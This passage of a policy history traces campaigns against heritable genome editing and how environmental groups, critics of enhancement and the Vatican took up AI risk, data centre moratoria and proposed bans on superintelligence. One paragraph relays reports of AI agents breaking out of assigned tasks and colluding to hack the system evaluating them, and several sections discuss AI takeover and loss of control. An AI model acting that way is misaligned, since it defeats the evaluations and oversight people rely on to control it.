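European officials were interested in the report's discussion of nanoparticles. In March 2004 Arnall was one of 17 experts the European Commission invited to contribute to a workshop on their risks, and he and Parr submitted a joint paper. The experts agreed unanimously that nobody could predict a nanoparticle's harmful effects from the known toxicity of the same material in bulk, according to the European Commission's *Nanotechnologies* (2004). They recommended containing free engineered nanoparticles, which was close to what Greenpeace had demanded the previous October. The Royal Society's advice in July 2004 against using loose nanoparticles to clean up pollution was even closer to Greenpeace's demand. The ETC Group and several toxicologists had been making similar arguments on both points for longer than Greenpeace had.

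Greenpeace later campaigned on the pollution that computers cause, focusing on toxic chemicals in electronics and the electricity that data centres use. It is unclear whether Greenpeace returned to the dangers of AI itself before 2023.

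## The campaign to halt heritable genome editing, 2015 to 2026

When Richard Hayes called for a worldwide ban on heritable genetic change in 2000, scientists had no precise way to alter a human embryo. They gained one in 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. In April 2015 a team at Sun Yat-sen University in China reported using gene editing on human embryos, apparently for the first time.

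### How an edit can go wrong

A scientist typically injects CRISPR molecules into an egg along with the sperm, or soon afterwards. The molecules cut both strands of the DNA at a matching sequence. The cell then repairs the break, and the scientist hopes it will copy a template that contains the corrected sequence. Every later cell descends from this one, so a successful edit or a mistake ends up throughout the child's body, including the child's eggs or sperm.

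Gene-editing molecules sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place, and the repair can delete or garble it. In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University tried to correct a gene for hereditary blindness in embryos. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost the entire chromosome, as Zimmer (2026) reported in The New York Times.

CRISPR may also edit only some of an embryo's cells, which produces a mixture called a mosaic. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that this is hard to detect because a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If a fraction *f* of the cells has an error, and the errors are spread at random, a sample of *n* cells will miss them with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With a tenth of the cells faulty and a sample of five, the test misses the error 59 percent of the time. Getting that below 5 percent would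 take a sample of 29 cells, and an embryo has only about 100 when clinics usually test it.

In June 2026 Egli's team reported better results with base editing, which nicks one strand of DNA and changes single genetic letters. They altered a gene that affects cholesterol and another that affects fetal haemoglobin, and found none of the extensive damage seen in 2020. This weakens the most alarming objection to editing embryos, but some of the embryos were still mosaics, so checking the result of an edit remains a problem.

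### The demand for a ban in 2015

The Center for Genetics and Society, which Hayes had founded, and Friends of the Earth, its ally against cloning, responded with a 50-page report, *Extreme Genetic Engineering and the Human Future* (2015). They published it on 30 November 2015, the day before scientists met in Washington for an international summit on gene editing. The Center also released a letter with about 150 signatures, according to its press statement *An open letter & report*.

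Shanks (2015), who drafted the joint report, thanked Hayes, Jim Thomas of the ETC Group and Gregor Wolbring for reviewing it, so people from the cloning and nanotechnology campaigns worked on the same document. The report called for national and international prohibitions, with no expiry date, on altering the human germline for reproduction. It argued that heritable editing was risky and almost never medically necessary, and that it could divide people into genetic "haves" and "have-nots".

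The campaigners asked for a ban only on the reproductive use of genome editing. Many of them had demanded more in 2002, when they wanted a moratorium on research cloning as well as a ban on cloned children. The narrower demand avoided the dispute over laboratory embryos that had defeated the cloning bills.

The report's summary quotes a warning from Jennifer Doudna, one of the developers of CRISPR, that once a discovery is out, anyone with basic training in molecular biology can use it. This is close to Joy's argument about knowledge, though the summary does not mention Joy or AI. Joy concluded from this kind of danger that people should give up some research. The campaigners wanted laws against one use of CRISPR, which could be enforced by policing clinics that implant embryos, an easier task than controlling ideas.

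### A budget clause that lasted a decade

Congress acted within weeks, though its decision is hard to trace to the campaigners. Testing a new treatment on people in the United States requires an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since fiscal 2016, a clause in the agency's annual funding law has stopped it from considering any trial that involves a heritable change to an embryo. The clause is often called the Aderholt Amendment, after Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican. Nita Lowey, a senior Democrat, complained that Congress had originally added it without debate.

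The clause nearly lapsed in 2019. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reported that Democrats left it out of a draft spending bill in May, then agreed to restore it in June. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, objected to restoring it. She carried a mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer and hoped that medicine could one day remove it from her family. Jeff Fortenberry, a Nebraska Republican whose daughter had needed 12 heart operations, answered that leaving such decisions to "maverick bioengineers" could do real harm.

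Wasserman Schultz's example is weaker than it sounds. A parent with one faulty copy of a gene passes it to only about half of their embryos, so her children could probably have embryos screened and implant one without the mutation. Lowey objected more convincingly that the clause stops the FDA from considering any case, however strong.

Congress has never passed a permanent law against cloning a child, yet it has renewed this one-year clause for a decade. Congress has to pass some funding law every year, and someone would have to defend creating genetically edited babies to get the clause dropped. Federal money cannot pay for research on human embryos, but the clause does not restrict privately funded laboratory work, so Egli could still do his experiments.

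### The children in China and the 2019 proposal

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in China, announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a third child was born later. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, to make the children resistant to HIV. Doctors could already prevent fathers with HIV from infecting their children, so the experiment exposed the twins to unknown risks for little benefit. Losing CCR5 may also make some other viral infections more dangerous.

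A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. In January 2026 he told The New York Times that the three children were healthy, but nobody has independently examined them. *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019) reported that at least half a dozen scientists had known that He planned to implant edited embryos, or had already done so, and kept his secret. Their silence supports the argument of Shanks, who had cited past research abuses as evidence that scientists cannot be relied on to police themselves.

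In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed a global moratorium in the journal Nature. They included the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, and Eric Lander. Governments would pledge not to allow pregnancies with edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and had broad support at home. Laboratory research could continue throughout.

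In 2000 Lander had favoured an absolute ban that would stand until society repealed it. The 2019 proposal was softer because the pledge was voluntary and would expire on its own. Lander told Cohen that countries could enforce it "by international opprobrium". MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) lists the outcomes the proposal left open, from never allowing heritable editing to allowing widespread enhancement.

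David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate who had helped organise the international summits, agreed that editing was not yet safe or medically justifiable but saw no need for a moratorium. The geneticist Helen O'Neill pointed out that many countries already had bans, but this did not address the countries without one, and the American clause nearly disappeared less than three months later.

In *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum*, the Center for Genetics and Society welcomed the proposal, writing that it had always wanted a permanent ban and expected careful deliberation to produce one. It was pleased that 62 scientists, bioethicists and executives, including people from a dozen companies, had also asked the US health secretary to support a moratorium. Several of these companies were developing gene therapies for patients, and a scandal over edited babies could have damaged their business.

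Governments never adopted the five-year pledge, which would have expired in 2024, about a year before companies began announcing plans to edit embryos.

### Ten more years

In May 2025 three gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium. They were the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade group with more than 400 members. The three groups cited a lack of safety evidence, few medical uses and no ethical consensus (ISCT, 2025). The Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) also calls for stronger laws and limits on access to equipment and materials, but the call has no legal force.

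The campaign's industry supporters had a commercial interest in the outcome. Gene therapy for a patient can cost millions of dollars, while Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded an embryo-editing company, estimated that editing an embryo might cost a few thousand. But this interest does not weaken the safety evidence, including the evidence of mosaicism.

By November the three organisations had added conditions that could take much longer than ten years to meet. In *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), they asked for safety data from several generations of non-human primates, a compelling medical justification and robust governance. Rhesus macaques take about four years to start breeding, so following three generations would take the whole decade even if the experiments began at once. The following August, Smith and Hunt (2026) again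 argued against any use for "at least the next 10 years" in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*. If supporters restart the ten years each time they defend the moratorium, it has no real end date, although researchers at least know from the conditions what evidence to collect.

### The companies and their backers

Undark identified three start-ups that were considering edited pregnancies in 2025. Preventive, based in San Francisco, has raised $30 million. According to The Independent, its backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and his husband Oliver Mulherin. Preventive says it wants to find out whether doctors can safely correct devastating genetic conditions before birth. It has considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

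Cathy Tie co-founded Manhattan Genomics, which closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. She then started Origin Genomics in New York. Origin says it will work only in the United States and obey the law. However, the Center for Genetics and Society reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie sees state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal restrictions. Legislators wrote such laws mainly for patients seeking unapproved treatments, so they probably would not cover an embryo.

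Bootstrap Bio, the third start-up, advertises greater intelligence and height. One of its founders has discussed testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Nucleus Genomics, which screens embryos for disease risks and for genes linked to height and intelligence, will pay for the next stage of Egli's research.

Estimates of how soon this work could produce a child vary widely. Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded the company Nucleostream, told a meeting in June 2025 that a well-funded team could probably do it abroad in 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, thought the technology was three to five years from clinical use. The three gene therapy organisations expected the safety research alone to take much more than a decade. The estimates differ partly because a team can produce a pregnancy long before it knows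 whether the child will be healthy.

### The case for permitted use

The couples with the best claim to embryo editing are those who would pass a serious disease to every embryo, like the couple with sickle cell anaemia whom Annas and his colleagues had discussed. These couples are rare. A 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders, which Undark describes, found that embryo editing might help with fewer than a dozen American births a year. A 2020 report by British and American scientific academies estimated that up to 200 couples in India would certainly pass on beta thalassaemia, a serious blood disorder, and that possibly thousands of African couples would certainly pass on sickle cell disease.

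Amato would start with these couples and later consider people who produce few embryos. When each embryo has an even chance of inheriting a faulty gene, the chance that all *n* embryos inherit it is (½)ⁿ. That is one in four with two embryos and less than one in a thousand with ten. But scientists usually edit embryos before they can test them, so a clinic would have to treat healthy embryos along with affected ones. Amato compares this to giving healthy people drugs to prevent HIV. The comparison holds only if editing is about as safe as those drugs, which nobody has shown.

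Others argue from the interests of the child. One investor, in a text message quoted in an article on the Center for Genetics and Society's website, called it "more humane to cure the disease earlier vs later". The argument is strong if the choice is between editing an embryo and treating a sick child. Usually, though, parents could implant a different embryo instead, in which case editing does not cure anyone who would otherwise have been ill. Fyodor Urnov, a Berkeley geneticist who develops gene editing himself, told Zimmer that ordinary embryo screening made much more sense.

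Berry drew a different conclusion from the small number of patients. He told the June 2025 meeting that editing embryos to cure disease had no real benefit, and he showed a slide describing germline modification as "Only for Enhancement". Campaigners had predicted for years that medical uses would lead to enhancement, but Berry, a supporter of germline modification, wanted to start with enhancement.

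### A temporary halt or a permanent ban

Catholic bishops, gene therapy companies and Friends of the Earth disagree about almost everything else, but they can all accept a halt on safety grounds because each has reasons not to want a sick edited child. The safety case weakens as the technique improves, and a campaign that relied only on the chromosome losses of 2020 would have lost much of its evidence by 2026. Shanks complained in 2015 that some supporters of moratoria reduced ethics to a question of safety, and the base-editing results make this complaint more pressing.

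A permanent ban needs reasons that would still hold if editing were perfectly safe. The Center for Genetics and Society gives two in *Proposed Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing is a Welcome First Step*. It argues that heritable editing is unnecessary, because nearly all couples at risk can screen embryos and the rest can use donated eggs or sperm. It also argues that editing would be hard to limit to preventing disease, so rich families might buy advantages for their children.

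The claim that editing is unneeded is harder to defend for the sickle cell couple, who may care a great deal about having a genetically related child. A regulator could permit editing for them alone, and a dozen births a year would not create a genetic upper class. Britain has had a similar rule since 2015, allowing clinics to replace faulty mitochondria, small structures in the cell with their own DNA, if a regulator approves each case. This has not led to designer babies, but it is an easy test of such a rule, because hardly anyone wants to replace mitochondria for enhancement.

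The companies' finances give more support to the second argument. A dozen American customers a year would probably not repay $30 million of investment, so even a company that began with rare diseases would have a reason to look for more customers. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, expects some parents to edit their children reluctantly. He imagines a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and feels obliged to change a future child's skin colour. This is the competition among parents that McKibben described, driven by prejudice rather than by the demand for university places in the earlier example.

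For now, biology limits how far that competition could go. Thousands of genes influence intelligence, and Egli guesses that scientists could change perhaps three to five in one embryo. Single changes that protect against disease are more plausible. An edit that lowered a healthy child's cholesterol would be an enhancement in the strict sense, but it would not make any other child worse off. A permanent ban would forbid that edit too, so its supporters have to argue that society cannot allow such edits without allowing other enhancements.

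In a 2020 survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. But majorities in 16 of those countries also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

### Who held the line

The main countries all prevented edited pregnancies in late 2026, but by very different means:

| Country | Present rule | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
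| United States | The FDA may not consider a trial | Congress leaves the clause out of a funding law |
| United Kingdom | Clinics may not implant an embryo with edited DNA | Parliament changes the law |
| France and Germany | Heritable changes are illegal | Each parliament changes its law; France would also have to leave the European convention on biomedicine |
| China | Implanting an edited embryo has been a crime in serious cases since 2021 | The legislature changes the criminal code |

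Fortune (2025) counted 70 countries that ban embryo editing outright or through funding restrictions. The American rule is the easiest of these to lose. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House's funding bill for 2027 keeps the rule, but Congress had not finished the budget by early December. *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Marcia Smith, 2026) reported a stopgap measure to fund the government until 11 December. Such measures normally carry over the previous year's conditions.

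Only three edited children are publicly known, all from He's experiment. The campaigners can take limited credit for this. France and Germany banned heritable changes before Hayes had an organisation, and the American clause came from a Republican whom Friends of the Earth did not need to persuade. The Center's clearest contribution was to keep asking whether people should make heritable changes at all while scientists debated when it would be safe.

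Scientists probably did more, by condemning He and, in some cases, by controlling the tools. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which Lander led in 2019, forbids germline use in its CRISPR licences. But scientists held back largely because the technique worked poorly. He Jiankui had shown that a determined scientist could produce a birth with it anyway, so technical difficulty slowed the field mainly by persuading responsible people to wait. The start-ups appeared in 2025, after base editing and similar methods had improved, which suggests that some of those holding back were only waiting for better tools. Law still matters to the start-ups, since they would otherwise have less reason to look at Honduras and the Emirates.

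### The meeting in Berkeley

Berry gave his talk at Lighthaven, at a conference of about 100 people organised by the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that promotes human genetic engineering. Lighthaven is a converted hotel that serves as a base for the rationalists, a community organised largely around LessWrong, an online forum where the dangers of AI are a major topic. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded the project and has ties to the rationalists, told Undark that AI was "pretty likely to completely destroy the world". He hopes germline engineering will make the next generation more intelligent and give it a better chance of preventing this.

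His plan could help only if AI remained controllable until the late 2040s, when a child conceived with edited genes in 2028 would turn 20. Supporters of the plan therefore have a reason to want AI development to slow down and embryo editing to speed up, whereas the Center for Genetics and Society has tried to stop heritable editing since it was founded.

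## How environmentalists and critics of enhancement responded to AI

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wants to genetically engineer the next generation because he fears AI. Bill McKibben has argued against both technologies since *Enough*, because he believes people find meaning by working against their limits. In later essays he came close to the views of AI risk advocates, but he still treated climate change as his main work.

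### McKibben and the pause letter

McKibben returned to AI in *Falter* (2019), a book mostly about climate change. In an interview with Scientific American, he said of the disasters people imagined AI causing, "Maybe they're true, maybe they're not." He was more concerned that, even if AI worked as intended, it would replace human beings as the measure of meaning. The Los Angeles Times (2019) asked him whether AI and gene editing might distract people from the climate. He answered that they felt "more peripheral" because they were not as far along, and compared the moment to 1989, when he was warning about warming that people could not yet see.

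In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. McKibben backed the letter in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient* as soon as it began to circulate. He didn't mention signing it, and he joked that Elon Musk's support might remind readers of the adage about stopped clocks, but he thought it sane to slow the work "by whatever peaceful means we can."

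McKibben took his evidence of danger from the journalist Ezra Klein but misstated it slightly. He wrote that ten percent of the people building AI systems think the systems might extinguish the human species. Klein had reported a 2022 survey that asked researchers how likely such an outcome was, and the median answer was 10 percent. At least half of the respondents therefore put the likelihood at 10 percent or more, so the worry was much more common than McKibben suggested.

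McKibben's best argument was that nobody needs to hurry. The usual example of AI's benefits was its success in predicting the structure of proteins, which should speed up the search for drugs. McKibben conceded that some people might die if scientists took a generation longer to do this without AI, but he thought avoiding extinction was the mathematically sound choice. Suppose, for illustration, that waiting leads to a million extra deaths a year for 30 years and lowers the chance of extinction by *p*. With eight billion people alive, waiting saves more lives than it loses if *p* × 8 billion is greater than 30 million, which means *p* must be above about 0.4 percentage points. If the danger is near 10 percent, waiting would have to remove only a small part of it. But a six-month pause might hardly reduce the danger at all if the laboratories then carried on as before.

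McKibben also wrote that people had so far reined in nuclear and biological weapons and designer babies, and could do it again. The pause letter likewise stated that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies, and a footnote listed human cloning and germline modification among the examples. AI risk advocates were relying on halts that the critics of enhancement had fought for, although the letter did not credit any campaigners. The precedents are weaker than they look, because hardly anyone wanted to clone a child in 2002 and editing an embryo worked badly, whereas more than a hundred million people were already using ChatGPT when the letter appeared.

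The laboratories did not pause, and in May 2023 McKibben signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement came from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. This is the clearest case of people from the earlier campaigns and AI risk advocacy signing the same document, though it contained no request to stop anything.

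### "Pull the plug"

By October 2026 McKibben wanted much more than a six-month pause. In *A human environmentalism*, McKibben (2026) listed the pollution from data centres, their demand for electricity and the threat to jobs. He also cited "serious people", many of whom worked or had recently worked in the leading laboratories, who thought AI had a real chance of killing most or all of humanity. Bill Gates's best guess, as McKibben relayed it, was a billion deaths. McKibben thought all this was good reason "to pull the plug on this technology, to the extent we still can".

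McKibben gave the danger of mass death only part of one paragraph, in which he relied entirely on other people's estimates and did not assess how it might happen. He gave far more space to what he called AI's attack on meaning. *The End of Nature* had mourned the loss of any place untouched by people. He felt the same sadness about AI, because people have defined themselves by their limits and AI's creators promise to remove them.

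McKibben deliberately chose a trivial example, chatbots that were producing imitation New Yorker cartoons with real cartoonists' signatures. Jason Adam Katzenstein, who draws for the magazine, complained that the aim was to make cartoonists obsolete because they cost money and take time. McKibben agreed, but thought the deeper loss was that something else was taking over a delightful part of human life. He also quoted a letter in which prominent mathematicians protested that AI was producing results without the understanding that years of training are supposed to develop. When software offered to write his letters, he refused because "The point is the doing."

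Katzenstein's complaint is the stronger of the two. In 2023 McKibben had written that anyone who only wanted to cover a marathon's distance quickly could drive a car. Cars are older than the modern marathon, and people still run it. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997 without spoiling chess. People can go on drawing and proving theorems for its own sake, but a magazine may stop paying them, and then most of them will have to spend their days doing something else. McKibben's argument is strongest where the pleasure of an activity depends on somebody needing the result. A mathematician who spends five years on a problem hopes to be the first to solve it, and a faster machine takes that hope away.

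McKibben called the essay "a digression of sorts", promised to return to climate and energy soon, and said he wouldn't often publish an edition like it. That is an odd way to treat a danger he thought might kill billions, though he could fairly reply that plenty of others were working on it and that he knew more about solar power than about AI.

### The campaign against data centres

Most environmental groups took up AI as an issue because of data centres. On 8 December 2025, more than 230 organisations sent Congress a letter asking for a national moratorium on approving and building them, according to Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025). Food & Water Watch, which had earlier campaigned against genetically modified food, organised the letter.

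Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025) gives five main grounds for a moratorium on data centres. If the number of data centres tripled in five years, they would use as much electricity as about 30 million households and as much water as 18.5 million. Fossil fuels supplied 56 percent of the centres' power. Electricity rates had risen 21.3 percent between 2021 and 2024, which the signers blamed largely on data centres. The last ground was an AI executive's prediction that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar work. The signers also mentioned social instability and economic concentration, but not machines escaping human control.

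The figures for power and water depend on a forecast. Data centres explain only part of the increase in bills, because fuel became more expensive after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and utilities were spending heavily on ageing grids. The central point still holds because companies were planning to add a very large load to the grid within a few years, and utilities usually pass such costs on to their customers.

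Several signers appear in the earlier cases. Greenpeace USA and Friends of the Earth US signed, as did the Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the Wingspread meeting on precaution in 1998. Eight climate groups with "350" in their names, after the international campaign that McKibben helped to found, also signed. So did two New York chapters of Third Act, an organisation for older activists that he also founded, as The New York Review of Books notes on its page *Bill McKibben*. The ETC Group and the Center for Genetics and Society are not on the list. The ETC Group's absence means little, because it works mostly outside the United States and the letter was for Congress.

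Six months later the campaign had more than doubled. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes a second letter, in which more than 520 organisations called for a halt to new very large ("hyperscale") data centres. The grounds quoted from the letter in the press release repeat those of December almost word for word. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth signed again, and a new national coalition began supporting local campaigns. The national Third Act organisation said it backed moratoria so people would have time "to get it right". A campaigner from Physicians for Social Responsibility in Pennsylvania asked for a precautionary approach in nearly the same terms that environmental groups had used about crops and nanoparticles.

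Greenpeace International made the demand global in October 2026. Its petition in *Break Free from Big Tech* asks world leaders to freeze the approval and construction of "mega data centres" until governments enforce strict standards on climate, water and community protection. Greenpeace also wants data centres to run entirely on new renewable energy. The page calls AI products "risky" and "unchecked" without explaining the risks. The petition doesn't revisit the fear of a machine takeover, which Greenpeace's 2003 report had dismissed.

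These demands could slow AI considerably, since companies need more computing power to train larger models and serve more customers. But Greenpeace's conditions for ending the freeze are unrelated to what the models can do. A company could meet all of them by using new solar power, recycling its cooling water and getting the neighbours' consent, and still train a dangerously capable system.

In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, supported it in the House. According to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, they proposed to stop new construction and updates until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, so the moratorium could continue even after the electricity and water problems ended. Sanders's concerns go beyond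 electricity bills to include mass surveillance and the use of faked videos in elections, which his office's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* also covers. Greenpeace USA, in *Tell Congress*, asks supporters to press for a national moratorium.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, but the campaign had more success elsewhere. Otchere (2026), in *The data center backlash that's uniting America*, treated New York's new statewide moratorium as a sign of how fast the movement was growing in both Democratic and Republican areas. A co-director of the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network counted 20 local moratoriums in that state alone by June. According to Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the groups asked in November for a halt on public lands, citing unresolved legal and tribal questions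 as well as water and energy. None of the earlier campaigns against a new technology had won so many local halts so quickly in the United States.

### Food & Water Watch and extinction

By September 2026 Food & Water Watch had adopted the central argument of AI risk advocacy, that AI could wipe out humanity, alongside its own arguments. Its letters had left this danger out. Its page *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, where supporters can write to Congress, opens with the claim that top AI scientists put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10 percent. The model letter quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman on losing control of the future to AI, then accuses executives like him of ruining communities with dirty data centres.

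The page supports the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported on 1 December that they were still pushing it. The bill differs from the data centre proposals in what it would stop:

| Proposal | What should stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to Congress, December 2025 | Approval and construction of new data centres | Adequate regulations protect people and the environment |
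| Greenpeace International petition | New mega data centres worldwide | Governments enforce climate, water and community standards |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | New data centres and updates | Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence | Permanent |
| Sanders and Casar | Other advanced AI development | A new federal agency has rules and a review process in place |

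The new agency would also oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence already built. The hardest part would be defining what is banned. According to Food & Water Watch, the ban covers systems whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can reliably check in advance whether a system meets the second test, though it describes the danger well. The first is easier to check, but existing models already outdo most people at mathematics and programming, so a court might conclude that the ban applied to products that millions of people use every day. McKibben wanted in 2003 to stop machines with "world-destroying potentialities", which raised the same problem of definition.

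Food & Water Watch continued to make this argument after the November elections. In *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI*, Schlosberg and Jones (2026) described AI development by companies such as Anthropic as a huge threat to the economy, democracy and the planet. The article was about advanced AI itself, although the organisation filed it under data centres.

Smaller environmental organisations made similar moves that autumn. The Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy (CASSE) argues that economies should stop growing and promotes the ideas of the economist Herman Daly, who signed Jeremy Rifkin's petition against cloning in 2002. In Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), Kirsten Stade of CASSE introduced the organisation's proposed Limits to AI Act. She began with reports of AI agents that had broken out of their assigned tasks and worked together to hack a system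 that was evaluating them, before turning to energy. She noted that the largest data centre of 2010 could draw 0.1 gigawatts and that Nvidia had announced plans for one a hundred times larger. The act is meant to address both kinds of threat.

Resilience's *Why artificial intelligence must be stopped now* (2026) concerns a slower loss of control. Its summary warns that people are handing executive control of finance, warfare, medicine and agriculture to "algorithms with no moral capacity". Greenpeace had asked its speakers about the same danger in 2002. This danger doesn't require machines to rebel, so an environmental organisation may find it easier to believe in than a takeover.

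Protesters in London marched from OpenAI's offices to those of Meta and Google DeepMind. They objected to the expansion of data centres and also wanted a pause in AI development until laws provided safety measures and democratic control. Gardels's *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (2026), an essay in the magazine Noema, opens with a photograph of the march.

### Friends of the Earth and the ETC Group

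In March 2024, before the data centre letters, the American branch of Friends of the Earth and several other groups published *Artificial Intelligence Threats to Climate Change*. The report warned about AI's energy and water use and its power to spread false claims about climate. The groups wanted companies to disclose their energy use and show that their products were safe for people and the environment. Friends of the Earth had earlier applied the same burden of proof, based on the precautionary principle, to nanomaterials. A developer that had to prove its models safe in every respect might be unable to release them, but the report focused on emissions and disinformation and did not discuss whether people could lose control of a model.

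The ETC Group came to AI through its earlier work on seeds and genes. In 2024 it published *Black Box Biotechnology* with two allies, the African Centre for Biodiversity and the Third World Network. The report examines AI tools that generate new genetic sequences and proteins, much as a chatbot generates text. The groups worried that nobody could explain why a model had proposed a particular sequence, and that companies were training the models on genetic data from poor countries without sharing the benefits.

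Such tools might also help someone design a plague, as Joy had feared. AI risk advocates share this fear, and the leading laboratories test their models for the danger. The ETC Group was more interested in who would own the tools and whether regulators could assess the organisms designed with them. It wanted governments to evaluate the technology under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, where it had sought moratoriums on gene drives and synthetic organisms. The ETC Group and AI risk advocates could easily cooperate on biological design, but there is no sign of a joint campaign.

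### The New Atlantis on "friendly" AI

Conservative critics of enhancement discussed AI takeover much earlier than the environmental groups did. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society founded in Washington in 2003, published many of these critics, including Leon Kass in its first issue. In 2011 two of its editors, Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, wrote *The Problem with "Friendly" Artificial Intelligence*. It criticized an idea that Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed since his transhumanist days, that researchers should work out how to build a "friendly" AI whose goals would remain good for people however powerful it became.

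Keiper and Schulman objected that the word "friendly" obscured the difficulty of deciding what is good for people. People disagree about this, and even one person's moral choices are often between two real goods. An engineer who promises a machine that will always benefit humanity is therefore promising to settle ethics first, and Keiper and Schulman saw no reason to think that calculation could settle it.

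Yudkowsky expected a carelessly built AI to be dangerous largely because human values are so hard to specify, so this objection is a good one against people who thought the task would be easy, but not against him. Keiper and Schulman treated the difficulty as a reason to doubt the whole project, while he treated it as a reason to start work before anyone built the machine. His conclusion was more useful if powerful AI was coming anyway. If people could still decide not to build it, the critics had given them a reason not to, though without proposing a ban.

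Schulman had also been sceptical of the technology, and argued in 2009 that minds do not work like computers. In *Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal* (2023), he took the new language models seriously as a breakthrough. In 2026 Schulman, as editor of The New Atlantis, and the journal itself signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which calls on governments to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Malo Bourgon also signed it. He is a leader of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded to work on friendly AI and which Schulman's co-written critique had targeted fifteen years earlier.

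### Fukuyama, Sandel and the Vatican

The philosophers who had argued against enhancement were less involved. Francis Fukuyama worked on the political power of internet companies. In a 2021 article in Foreign Affairs, he and two co-authors proposed letting independent firms filter what people see on platforms such as Facebook, so that no single company could control political debate. This fits his earlier view that the most worrying technologies do harm while giving people what they want, but the proposal would do nothing about an AI that its owners could no longer control.

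Michael Sandel has taught a Harvard course on the ethics of AI and biotechnology. He told the university's Gazette in 2020 that AI raised concerns about privacy and surveillance, bias, and the role of human judgment. He thought the last was the deepest because it raises the question of whether some decisions must be made by a person, even if a machine could make them more accurately. This concern does not depend on AI being dangerous, and it resembles his objection to designing children, in which he also distrusted the wish to master everything.

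The Catholic Church, whose bishops had been central to the campaign against research cloning, went further. Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV said he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution with an encyclical on the rights of workers, and the new pope expected AI to pose similar challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. In May 2026 he addressed AI in his own encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. Encyclicals are among the most authoritative documents a pope issues.

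*Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note that the Vatican published in January 2025 under Pope Francis, described autonomous weapons as an existential risk because they might threaten the survival of whole regions or even of humanity. Most of the note is about why machine intelligence differs from human intelligence, and what people owe one another in work, education and medicine. The note put dignity first, as Kass did, but used it to support a specific demand, Francis's call for a ban on the use of autonomous weapons.

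### Who signed the joint declarations

The largest joint declaration is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. The text, reproduced on an internet forum (plex, 2025), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the two conditions about scientific consensus and public support are met. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, counted 134,015 signatures by June 2026. The institute emphasised that Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed too. It is unclear how many of the earlier campaigners also signed.

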